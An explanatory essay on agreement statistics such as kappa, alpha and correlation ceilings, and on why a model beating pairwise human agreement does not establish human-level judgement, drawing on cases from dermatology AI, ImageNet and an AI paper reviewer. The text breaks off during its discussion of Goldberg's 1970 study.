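# Why beating pairwise human agreement does not show human-level judgement

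## What does it mean for a model to beat pairwise human agreement?

Pairwise human agreement measures how often, or how strongly, two people agree when they judge the same things independently. Machine-learning researchers use it to assess models that make the same judgements, such as a program that marks online comments as abusive, or a large language model (LLM) that picks the better of two chatbot answers. They ask several people to do the task, then measure how well those people agree with one another and how well the model agrees with them. A model beats pairwise human agreement when it agrees with the people more than they agree with one another. Papers often then call such a model "human-level", or as good as an expert.

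Raters (many papers call them annotators or coders) are the people who judge items and give each one a label, which can be a category or a score. An item's majority label is the one most raters chose. In some projects, raters discuss their disagreements until they agree on a single answer, called the adjudicated label. A majority or adjudicated label can differ from the correct label, which is the true answer where there is one, because three raters can misread the same sentence in the same way.

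Researchers use agreement instead of accuracy because many tasks have no answer key. Nobody can look up whether a summary is fluent or an argument persuasive, but researchers can check whether people working separately from the same instructions assign the same labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008) argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that consistent results suggest the raters have understood the instructions similarly and will keep applying them consistently. Agreement is therefore evidence of reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that raters have in common, as opposed to individual noise. It cannot establish that the labels are right because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

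### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same label, divided by the total number of items. With more than two raters, it is averaged over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement inflates it. Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) gave the standard warning that if two raters label at random, each using one of two categories 95% of the time, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly lower than the agreement expected from guessing.

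Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed percent agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One rater uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so $p_e$ = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means that 70 per cent agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

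Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within items to the disagreement expected if the labels were drawn at random from the whole pool. Its scale is read like kappa's. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that Krippendorff intended it for interchangeable raters. They doubt that a person and a model are interchangeable, because human errors tend to be random while a model's tend to be systematic.

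For scores on a scale, many papers report a correlation between raters, which measures whether their scores rise and fall together. A rater who always scores one point below a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague but never gives the same score. Rank correlations such as Spearman's rho have a further problem on five-point scales, where many items tie.

### Ten items by hand

Suppose three raters (A, B and C) and a model read ten customer reviews and label each as a complaint (Y) or not (N).

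| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Y | Y | N | N | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N |
| Rater B | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N |
| Rater C | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y |
| Majority label | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N |
| Model | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y |

A and B give the same label to items 1 to 4, 9 and 10, so they agree on 60% of the items. The other two pairs also agree on 60%. Each rater labels five of the ten items Y, so $p_e$ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2 for each pair.

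The model matches A on five items, B on five and C on seven, for an average agreement of 57%. It labels six items Y, but $p_e$ is still 0.5 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the kappas are 0, 0 and 0.4. The model differs from the majority label only on items 2, 4 and 10.

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 60% | 0.20 |
| Model with one human (average) | 57% | 0.13 |
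| Model with majority label | 70% | 0.40 |

This model agrees with the raters slightly less than they agree with one another. A paper that compared the model's 70% with the raters' 60% could still report that the model beat humans by ten points.

The two percentages measure different things, since pairwise agreement compares raters with each other and the model's score compares it with the majority label. A and B disagree whenever either of them departs from the majority, and each does so twice, so they disagree on four items. Only the model's own departures count against it, because the vote has already removed most of the raters' individual ones. Each rater scores 80% against the same majority label, well above the model. That 80% is inflated, however, because each rater's vote helped to make the majority. Leaving out one rater at a time and keeping only the items on which the other two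 agree removes this advantage. Over the three rounds, the rater left out matches the other two in 12 of 18 cases, and the model matches them in 11.

Carletta objected to a similar practice in 1996. One team had measured the reliability of seven raters by how often they agreed with their own majority. With two categories, that statistic cannot fall below 50%, and it implicitly treats the majority as an "expert" that is always right.

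### The mixed comparison in practice

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, distinguish three ways to compare a model's agreement with that of human raters. Their "raw gap" is the difference between human–human agreement and the model's agreement with a pooled label, here the median of the human ratings. Their "matched gap" replaces the human–human figure with the agreement between each rater and the median of the remaining raters. Their "pairwise gap" leaves the ratings unpooled and treats the model as one more rater. They recalculated results from three studies of LLMs that grade code summaries, commit messages (a programmer's notes on a change to the code) and the readability of code. On the matched comparison, the best model from each study scored below the human baseline overall.

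The choice of target matters most where models and people have similar scores. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, alpha among the students averaged 0.61, and twelve of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against individual students. The human figure falls within that range, so the choice of target alone could determine whether a model near 0.61 scores above or below it.

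Papers make the mixed comparison with correlations as well as percentages. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares the model's correlation with the mean score of 16 experts to the correlations between individual experts, and concludes that the model follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. The numbers support this, but a fairer comparison would have used an individual expert's correlation with the mean of the other fifteen.

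Correcting the comparison does not always erase the model's lead. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that an LLM matched the human majority on which of two arguments was more persuasive 72.0% of the time, "substantially above" pairwise human agreement, at 56.0%. But in the same table, an average of 65.2% of raters sided with the majority, and measuring the LLM against that figure shrinks its lead from 16 points to about 7. When the researchers removed one rater at a time, the LLM agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the removed rater did in 84.1% of comparisons. The LLM's lead therefore seems real, but smaller than the pairwise comparison suggests.

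Other researchers use the same pairwise measure for people and models. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, computed alpha separately for every pair of raters, human or model, on the items both had rated. On whether a variable's name suits its value, people averaged 0.52 with one another and 0.49 with the models. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses average pairwise agreement for both, and on that measure the models did as well as the human raters or better. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigQual-Bench*, a benchmark for the quality of scientific figures, report a model's fit to the mean human rating alongside pairwise human agreement, but they warn in the abstract that the two measure different things.

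### A worked case: "Who Annotates in NLP?"

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) contains all three comparisons, and they do not all support the same conclusion. The study examines how fully papers in natural language processing (NLP) describe their human annotation, including where the raters came from, what training and pay they received, and how the researchers resolved disagreements. An LLM extracted this information from 1,603 papers. To check the extraction, twelve researchers recorded the same information by hand for 41 other papers, which contained 72 annotation tasks. At least two of them worked on each paper independently and then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained.

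| Comparison | Matching answers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 79.2% | 0.585 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with adjudicated labels | 79.9% | 0.606 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with individual annotations | 74.8% | 0.602 |

The abstract sets the alpha of 0.606 beside the 0.585 and calls the model's agreement "human-comparable". The body of the paper adds that the model is slightly more stable against the gold standard than people are with one another. This mixed comparison favours the model, and a rough calculation indicates by how much. Where two annotators agreed, their answer presumably became the label. Where they differed, the adjudicated label would usually have been one of their two answers. An average annotator would then match the adjudicated labels on 79.2% of answers plus up to half of the remaining 20.8%, which is as much as 89.6%. That estimate unfairly favours the annotators,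 since their own answers went into the labels, but the model's 79.9% still doesn't show that it did better than they did. The figure does show that the model recovers the consensus answer about four times in five, which is what the team used it for and is useful to somebody building a dataset.

The paper also reports the fairer comparison, between the model and the annotators' individual answers before any discussion. The model matched those answers 74.8% of the time, which is 4.4 percentage points below the rate at which the annotators matched one another and 5.1 points below the model's score against the adjudicated labels.

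Alpha reverses the order, putting the model ahead by 0.602 to 0.585. The two results can coexist because alpha discounts the chance agreement that unevenly distributed labels produce, and because the published figure is an equally weighted average over 25 categories, so one category can change it considerably. For "nation of origin", which few papers mention, the annotators agreed 88.7% of the time but had an alpha of −0.052, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of positive cases. The model's alpha for that category, against the adjudicated labels, was 0.653. Without that category, the human average is 0.612 and the model's is 0.604, so people lead. Without "paper's topic", where the model did far worse than the annotators, the model's lead grows to 0.619 against 0.581. There is no good reason to drop either category, but a difference of 0.02 that depends on a single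 category is too small to rank the model against the annotators. The human 0.585 in the fairer comparison also includes the unstable value for "nation of origin".

The scoring adds to the uncertainty because the category figures come from only 71 tasks for the human pairs and 64 for the model, and because some rules for comparing the model's answers with the adjudicated ones were lenient. If an answer was a list, any overlap counted as a match. "Human-comparable" seems about right for the alphas and somewhat generous for the 74.8%, but nothing in the table supports "better than human".

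### From agreement to judgement

Even when a model beats pairwise human agreement in a fair comparison, it is still unclear what a reader may conclude from the result. *Auto-Features* (2026), which uses an LLM to link phrases in car adverts to a catalogue of features, reports a kappa of 0.682 between the model and human annotators and 0.641 between the annotators themselves. It claims only that the model is as reliable as one additional human annotator. The evidence is also limited, since only 108 of the tasks had been done by two people, while the model did 1,301. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) goes further. It reports that an LLM pipeline agreed with three experts on 95.7% of labels, against 92.6% among the experts, and concludes that the *quality* of the pipeline's annotations is comparable to or slightly above the level of agreement among experts,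 although these figures measure only agreement.

The claim that a model judges at human level is stronger still. Judgement, in the ordinary sense, means reaching a verdict by weighing the relevant considerations, in new cases as well as familiar ones. An agreement score measures how often the model's labels matched those of one group of raters on one set of items. To conclude that a model judges at human level because it agrees with people more than they agree with each other, we need a further premise about how it reached its labels and how it would label other items.

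## What did Lipton and Steinhardt object to in claims of human-level performance?

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticise four habits they saw spreading in their field: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which part of a new method produced the improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. Their objection to "human-level" claims is a single paragraph in the section on language. It disputes how researchers describe their results, but not the results themselves. They wrote the paper for a debate workshop at a machine-learning conference, took many examples from their own work, and added that a paper with one of these habits is not necessarily bad.

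The section covers three kinds of misuse. A suggestive definition gives a new technical concept a name that already has an everyday meaning. An overloaded term has an exact technical meaning, but authors also use it for something else. For example, "deconvolution" means the reversal of a mathematical operation, but it became the name of a different operation in neural networks. A suitcase word, a term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, combines several meanings. One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples is "generalization", which can mean doing well on unseen examples from the same source as the training data, or carrying over to another population or to the world outside the experiment. A team that demonstrates only the first can leave readers believing it has shown the second.

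### Suggestive terms

Lipton and Steinhardt object to "human-level" as a suggestive definition, a technical term whose name carries connotations that nobody has argued for. Their other examples include "curiosity" for a training technique and "thought vectors" for a component of a model. The *ACM Queue* version adds "fear", the name of one of Lipton's own techniques. In each case, researchers name something they can measure after a human capacity, and readers assume it includes whatever else that capacity normally involves. The problem persists because later authors must either repeat the misleading term or confuse people by replacing it. Lipton and Steinhardt would still keep some of this language, suitably qualified, because an analogy with the mind can inspire good research.

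"Human-level" works in a similar way. In a results table, it means that a model scored about as well as some people did. But a person who scores well on a diagnostic quiz has usually been trained in medicine, and can also take a history and recognise a case that the quiz left out. It is fairly safe to infer these other abilities from a person's score, but somebody has to test whether a model has them.

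### "Dermatologist-level" classification

Their main example is a famous paper on skin cancer. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took a neural network that could already sort everyday photographs and trained it further on skin images. Their dataset contained 129,450 images and 2,032 diseases. They then compared the network with at least 21 board-certified dermatologists on three sets of images for which biopsies had settled the diagnosis:

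- 135 photographs of either common skin cancers (carcinomas) or harmless growths called seborrheic keratoses
- 130 photographs of either melanomas or benign moles
- 111 images of melanomas or benign moles taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument

For each image, the dermatologists chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. The network gave a probability of cancer, and the researchers chose a cut-off to turn it into a decision. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity, the share of cancers flagged, but reduces specificity, the share of harmless lesions cleared. Plotting sensitivity against specificity for every cut-off produces a curve. Most of the dermatologists fell below it, so the network could have matched their sensitivity with fewer false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.91 in each test. AUC is the chance that the network gives a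 randomly chosen cancer a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, and guessing would score 0.5.

Lipton and Steinhardt object that classifiers and dermatologists "perform fundamentally different tasks". Dermatologists meet a wide variety of circumstances and must cope with unpredictable changes. The classifier achieves low error only on "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) test data, which in practice means new examples from the same sources as the training examples. Esteva and colleagues took their test images from three collections that also supplied the wider dataset, though they ensured that no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets.

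The criticism is a little unfair to the experiment, because the doctors and the network answered the same question about the same pictures. Esteva and colleagues restricted the comparison to images, acknowledged that dermatologists also use context, and called for tests in real clinics. The criticism applies better to the title and to the abstract, in which they credit the network with "a level of competence comparable to dermatologists" and anticipate smartphones providing "low-cost universal access to vital diagnostic care".

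### Later tests of skin-cancer classifiers

Later studies have tested both halves of the objection, starting with performance on unfamiliar images. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) built a classifier based on Esteva's algorithm and tested it on 440 clinic photographs with confirmed diagnoses, mostly of patients with very light or dark skin. Its AUC dropped from 0.88 on its own test set to 0.53, close to guessing. Without the uncommon diseases, it was 0.62. The new images were also harder, because doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless. The journal version, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), adds that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases.

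In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) changed the diseases more drastically. They took a network trained on images of skin growths, mostly from cancer-focused collections, and tested it on images dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections. To make the test fair, they kept the visual features the network had learned and trained a simple new classifier on them. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers per category, fell from 0.62 on eight familiar categories to 0.21 on seven new ones, where guessing would give about 0.14. A general-purpose network with no dermatology training reached 0.31. The networks also differ in design and scale, but the result suggests that specialising in one set of diseases can leave a model worse at classifying others.

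*Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how a photographic test differs from a doctor's job. The study compared another classifier with 44 dermatologists who saw only photographs, and with the diagnoses that 65 physicians had recorded after examining the patients.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
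|---|---|---|
| Classifier, sample of cases | 66.9% | 87.4% |
| Dermatologists with photographs only | 65.8% | 85.7% |
| Classifier, all 10,426 cases | 62.7% | 90.0% |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 70.2% | 95.6% |

The classifier matched dermatologists who had to work the way it did, but was worse than doctors who could examine the patient and take a history, as doctors normally do.

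Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, studied an AI system already in use at a British hospital. The hospital's rules excluded many difficult cases, including ulcerated lesions, lesions larger than 2.3 cm and those obscured by scars or tattoos. Whether the system performed at the level of a dermatologist depends on which part of the work is measured. Among lesions with a biopsy result, it had a sensitivity of 95.3%, against 88.5% for dermatologists, but a specificity of only 21%, against 61%. It gave the exact diagnosis in 28.6% of cases, against 61.6% for the dermatologists. Some of the false alarms occurred because its designers had deliberately set it to err on the side of caution. The dermatologists could also see its diagnosis before giving theirs. Human reviewers caught four cancers that the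 system had classified as benign.

The narrow version of the 2017 claim has held up fairly well. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, combined 11 studies that had assessed patients as they came to the clinic. In detecting melanoma from dermoscope images, AI had a pooled sensitivity of 80.9% and specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists. But nine of the studies had preselected patients with suspicious or pigmented lesions, and nine reduced the diagnosis to melanoma or not melanoma. The hope that AI would perform as well outside the clinic has less support. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a review of 18 studies, found a pooled AUC of about 0.88 but substantially worse performance in community settings and on smartphone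 images.

### ImageNet and reading comprehension

Lipton and Steinhardt contrast the dermatology paper with one that they thought qualified its claim better. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by Kaiming He's team at Microsoft, reported surpassing human-level performance on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. All five of the system's guesses were wrong for 4.94% of the images. The human error rate, which later researchers measured again, was 5.1% and came from one trained person who had labelled 1,500 images. He's team explained that algorithms have an advantage in telling apart the dataset's 120 kinds of dog, but that their system still failed on images people find easy, especially where context matters. They warned that a better result on "this particular dataset" did not make machine vision better than human vision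 in general.

That care did little good outside the field. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a popular article that described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities", and blame part of the problem on incentives, because hints of human-level performance make headlines, which attract investors. As evidence against the article's claim, they cite a network that classified "Asians dressed in red" as ping-pong balls. That example comes from *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), by Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cisse, which also gives evidence that a dataset's score can understate a model's accuracy as well as overstate it. Stock and Cisse had people assess the networks' supposed mistakes, and concluded that ImageNet scores "vastly underestimated" the networks' accuracy.

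As a technical term, "reading comprehension" has lost its everyday meaning altogether. Lipton and Steinhardt recall that it was once a grand challenge of AI and complain that it now refers to making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Earlier in the paper they describe an analysis of one such dataset, built from news articles. A reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, only 2% required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score on that dataset is a real achievement, but someone who hears that a model has mastered "reading comprehension" will probably imagine a program that can follow a whole article, and may conclude that the field has solved that harder problem.

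### Extending the objection to agreement scores

Lipton and Steinhardt do not discuss agreement statistics. Their two main comparisons with people also had an answer key, which came from biopsies in the dermatology tests and from the dataset's labels in ImageNet. Applying their caution to pairwise human agreement therefore extends their argument, and parts of that extension need support from other sources.

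Suppose several people label 1,000 comments from a gaming forum as abusive or not. They agree with one another 80% of the time, and a model agrees with each of them 84% of the time on average. Getting from that result to the claim that the model judges abuse at human level takes four steps.

To move from a claim about the dataset to one about the task, the model has to do as well on abusive comments generally, including those from other forums and those with new slang. Lipton and Steinhardt address this step directly when they discuss i.i.d. data and when they prefer a claim about ImageNet classification to one about object recognition. A good test would collect comments from a second forum and again measure both the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Measuring only the model would be unfair, since people may also agree less on unfamiliar material, much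 as the dermatologists did worse on uncommon diseases.

Besides labelling comments, moderators can read the rest of the conversation, hear an appeal, or notice that a rule has stopped working. The dermatologist example also covers this difference between the task and the job, and Han and colleagues' results show why it matters for the human side of the comparison. Raters who see one comment at a time might agree less than moderators who can look up the context. If so, the 80% would understate how well people agree when doing the job.

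Lipton and Steinhardt don't directly address the difference between agreement and accuracy, because they assume the answer key is correct. If most raters mistake a sarcastic remark for a threat, a model that reads it correctly will agree with them less than a model that makes the same mistake. The dermatology paper contains an example of the problem. Before the biopsy tests, Esteva and colleagues had the network and two dermatologists sort images into three broad classes. The network scored 72.1% and the dermatologists scored 65.6% and 66.0%. But other dermatologists had supplied the labels, not always with a biopsy to go on, so the scores partly measured agreement with colleagues. Although the network scored higher, the team called the result "inconclusive" and relied instead on the biopsy tests. Researchers can do that only where something like a biopsy exists.

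A model could be right about every comment in the sample by recognising the usernames of frequent offenders, without weighing the words, the target or the context. Lipton and Steinhardt address part of this gap between accuracy and judgement. They object to words that attribute mental capacities to programs, and their ping-pong example shows a network using the wrong cue. They do not define judgement or propose a test for it, and whether any such test could establish understanding is also disputed.

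A claim can fail at one step even if it holds at another. The forum model might label comments very well everywhere and still be unable to replace a moderator. It might also be more accurate than its raters, but we couldn't tell that from the 84%.

### Bowman's case against underclaiming

Researchers can overcorrect in response to these warnings. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that many NLP researchers had begun to understate their systems' abilities, often in reaction to hype. He calls this underclaiming and draws his evidence largely from how papers cite one another.

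One of Bowman's cases involves SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that automatically altering its passages fooled leading models but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests, yet prominent papers kept citing the 2017 failure as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and found that none had examined a model released after summer 2019.

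He is equally doubtful about test sets that researchers build from items a model gets wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a set of its own mistakes. A careful person could also score zero on such a set, because much of the disagreement among raters reflects subjective judgement, and a rater in the minority is marked wrong even when their answer is defensible.

Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming does harm. First, a company that can see a system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it does not really understand language, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Second, governments and researchers cannot plan for the effects of capable systems if experts keep telling them that the systems don't work. He suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than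 the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

The evidence on skin cancer is easy to misuse in this way. The AUC of 0.53 comes from a rebuilt version of a 2017 method, tested on images that included many ambiguous lesions. Kunwor and colleagues' figure of 0.21 comes from a network specialised in skin growths, while the best dermatology model in the same study reached 0.36. Quoting either 0.53 or 0.21 as the performance of "medical AI" would be underclaiming. It would also be underclaiming to dismiss every model that beats pairwise human agreement, because some, such as the one in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, stay ahead in a fairer comparison.

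Bowman's position and Lipton and Steinhardt's are closer than they may appear. Bowman accepts that hype is real and harmful, and cites a claim of human parity in machine translation that "severely overstates what has been accomplished". Lipton and Steinhardt ask authors to be clear about which problems are solved as well as which are open. Bowman also thanks Steinhardt for comments on a draft. If they disagree at all, it is about which mistake the field makes more often, and the more common mistake may well have changed between 2018 and 2021.

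Wording can satisfy both by describing the test specifically and stating the success plainly. A report on the forum model could say, "On 1,000 comments from one gaming forum, the model agreed with individual raters 84% of the time, compared with 80% between raters." It would also be fair to say that the model was at least as consistent with the raters as they were with one another. Claiming "human-level moderation" would require evidence from actual moderation work, and claiming that "the model merely imitates its raters" would require evidence about how it reached its labels. Even the disputed adjective can be acceptable with enough detail. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues conclude that AI achieves "dermatologist-level performance for dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis", which names the disease and the type of image, and they call for larger studies with unselected patients.

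## Why can a model agree with people more than they agree with one another?

When two people label the same items, careless mistakes by either person lower their agreement. Replacing one person with a model removes that person's mistakes and adds the model's. A model that makes fewer such mistakes will therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another, even if it has no knowledge that they lack.

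### Two labels

Suppose a large pool of raters labels forum comments as abusive or not. The majority label for a comment is the one that most of the pool would give it. Each rater gives that label with probability $p$, independently of the others. For simplicity, $p$ is above one half and is the same for every rater and comment.

Two raters agree if both give the majority label or if both give the other one, so they agree at the rate

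$$A_{\text{human}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The model gives the majority label with probability $m$, and its departures from that label have nothing to do with any particular rater's. It agrees with a rater at the rate

$$A_{\text{model}} = mp + (1-m)(1-p)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{human}} = p(m-p) - (1-p)(m-p) = (m-p)(2p-1)$$

Because $p$ is above one half, $2p-1$ is positive. The model therefore agrees with raters more than they agree with one another exactly when $m$ exceeds $p$, that is, when it gives the majority label more often than a rater does.

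If $p$ = 0.7, two raters agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of comments. Three possible models compare with them as follows:

| How often the model gives the majority label | Its agreement with one rater | Its lead over the raters |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | none |
| 75% | 60% | 2 points |
| 100% | 70% | 12 points |

No model can do better than 70% here, because the raters depart from the majority label 30% of the time and nothing about the comment predicts when. A model that scores 70% has therefore predicted the pool's preferred label perfectly.

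A model that reproduced the raters' behaviour exactly, including their unpredictable slips, would only tie with them, as the first row shows. The model in the last row beats them by 12 points because it is more consistent than any of them. A model can therefore score higher by departing from human behaviour in this respect, which makes "human-level" an odd description of a high score.

On these assumptions, a model that beats pairwise human agreement is closer to the group's shared opinion than a typical member is. That is a real achievement, and it is useful to somebody who wants to know what the group thinks. It doesn't show that the shared opinion is right, because the algebra doesn't include the correct label. The algebra also doesn't depend on whether raters depart from the majority label out of carelessness or because they hold a different opinion.

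### Scores and the square-root ceiling

The same rule holds for scores. Treat each rating as a signal that all the raters share plus noise that belongs to one rater:

$$X_j = S + E_j$$

Here $S$ is the average score that an endless panel would give the item, and $E_j$ is rater $j$'s departure from it. The departures are unrelated to $S$ and to one another. If all raters are equally noisy, the correlation between any two of them is

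$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

This is the reliability of a single rating. A perfect predictor would output $S$ itself, with no noise of its own, and its correlation with one rater would be

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(S)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

If two raters correlate at 0.41, a perfect predictor would correlate with one of them at √0.41, or about 0.64. A model that correlates with a rater at 0.50 would agree with that rater much more than the other rater does, though still far less than a perfect predictor would.

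An imperfect model whose output correlates with the signal at $q$ correlates with one rater at $q\sqrt{r}$. This exceeds $r$, the correlation between two raters, only when $q$ exceeds $\sqrt{r}$, which is a single rater's correlation with the signal. So, as with labels, the model agrees with a rater more than two raters agree with each other when it follows their shared opinion more closely than one rater does.

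The square-root relationship also holds for labels after correcting for chance. If the two labels are equally common, kappa between two raters is $(2p-1)^2$, and kappa between a rater and a model that always gives the majority label is $2p-1$. With $p$ = 0.7, these kappas are 0.16 and 0.40.

Psychologists have long used this rule in classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in tests. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with people's ratings of how authentic images look, uses it to set a ceiling, then lowers the ceiling because the networks are noisy too. Ten separately trained copies of the same network do not give identical scores. The corrected ceiling is the square root of the product of the human and network reliabilities, so a model keeps its full advantage over people only if it is perfectly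 consistent.

The simple derivation does not account for some items being noisier than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) proves a version of the rule that does. Its ceiling applies to the average rating of each item, and the square of that ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate panels' averages. Cumlin knew of no public dataset rated by two panels, so tested this by splitting each dataset's raters in half and using one half to predict the correlation between the halves. For one collection of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual one was 0.801. For films, the prediction was 0.734 and the actual correlation was 0.728. The prediction was least accurate for a second speech collection, where it was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

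Knowing the ceiling helps explain a weak score. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.39 with the average rating. Noise in the ratings explains part of this, since even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.70, but the program still fell about 0.31 short of that ceiling and could have done better.

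*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings by 80 trained people of how fluently others speak a second language. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on average, so a single rater should correlate with the shared signal at √0.393, or 0.63. The measured correlation between one rater and the consensus of all 80 was 0.62. Comparing a model's correlation with that consensus to 0.393 would therefore set the human baseline more than 0.2 too low. The study instead uses 0.60 to 0.62 as the human baseline, and distinguishes this from the 0.99 that a perfect model could reach against so large a panel.

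The median rater in that study correlated with the consensus at 0.73, so some weak raters presumably lower the single-rater figure. Beating the average rater in such a pool is easier than beating the median rater.

### An AI reviewer of research papers

Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview* reports one of the narrowest wins of this kind. It describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which looks up related work and writes a review of a research paper. To test the system, Jiang and Ng had it score submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. An LLM rated each submission on seven qualities, including originality, the soundness of its experiments and the clarity of its writing. A linear regression then combined the ratings into one score, using weights fitted to the scores human reviewers had given 150 of the papers.

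On 147 other papers, the AI's score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, and two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.41. Jiang and Ng say this suggests that the system is "approaching human-level performance".

The comparison is fair because it measures both the AI and the humans against a single reviewer. But the ceiling is about 0.64, and dividing 0.42 by 0.64 suggests that the AI's score correlates with the reviewers' shared opinion at about 0.66, compared with 0.64 for one reviewer. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.) Squaring these correlations shows that each accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in the shared opinion. With 147 papers, either correlation could easily be off by 0.1, so the result is a tie.

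Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose a more informative way to express such a result. They score a classifier against one rater at a time, then calculate its "rater equivalence", the number of raters it would take to match that score. In the signal-and-noise model, the average of two reviewers would correlate with a third at about 0.49. The AI reviewer's correlation is 0.42, so it is equivalent to one reviewer, or very slightly more. Describing it as "as good as one more reviewer" is accurate and useful, and is a much weaker claim than "human-level reviewing".

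Jiang and Ng also tested how well the scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. One human reviewer's score had an AUC of 0.84, and the AI's had 0.75. They point out that this comparison favours the humans, because the conference partly based its decisions on the human scores. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the human reviewers were better.

The regression helps explain how the AI came to agree with reviewers as much as they agreed with one another. Its weights came from many reviewers' scores, so one reviewer's bad mood or personal enthusiasm had little effect on them. It also applied the same weights to every paper. Psychologists had tried much the same method more than fifty years earlier.

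### Goldberg's model of the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula that imitates an expert could be more accurate than the expert. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's results on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, so accuracy could be measured against an outside standard.

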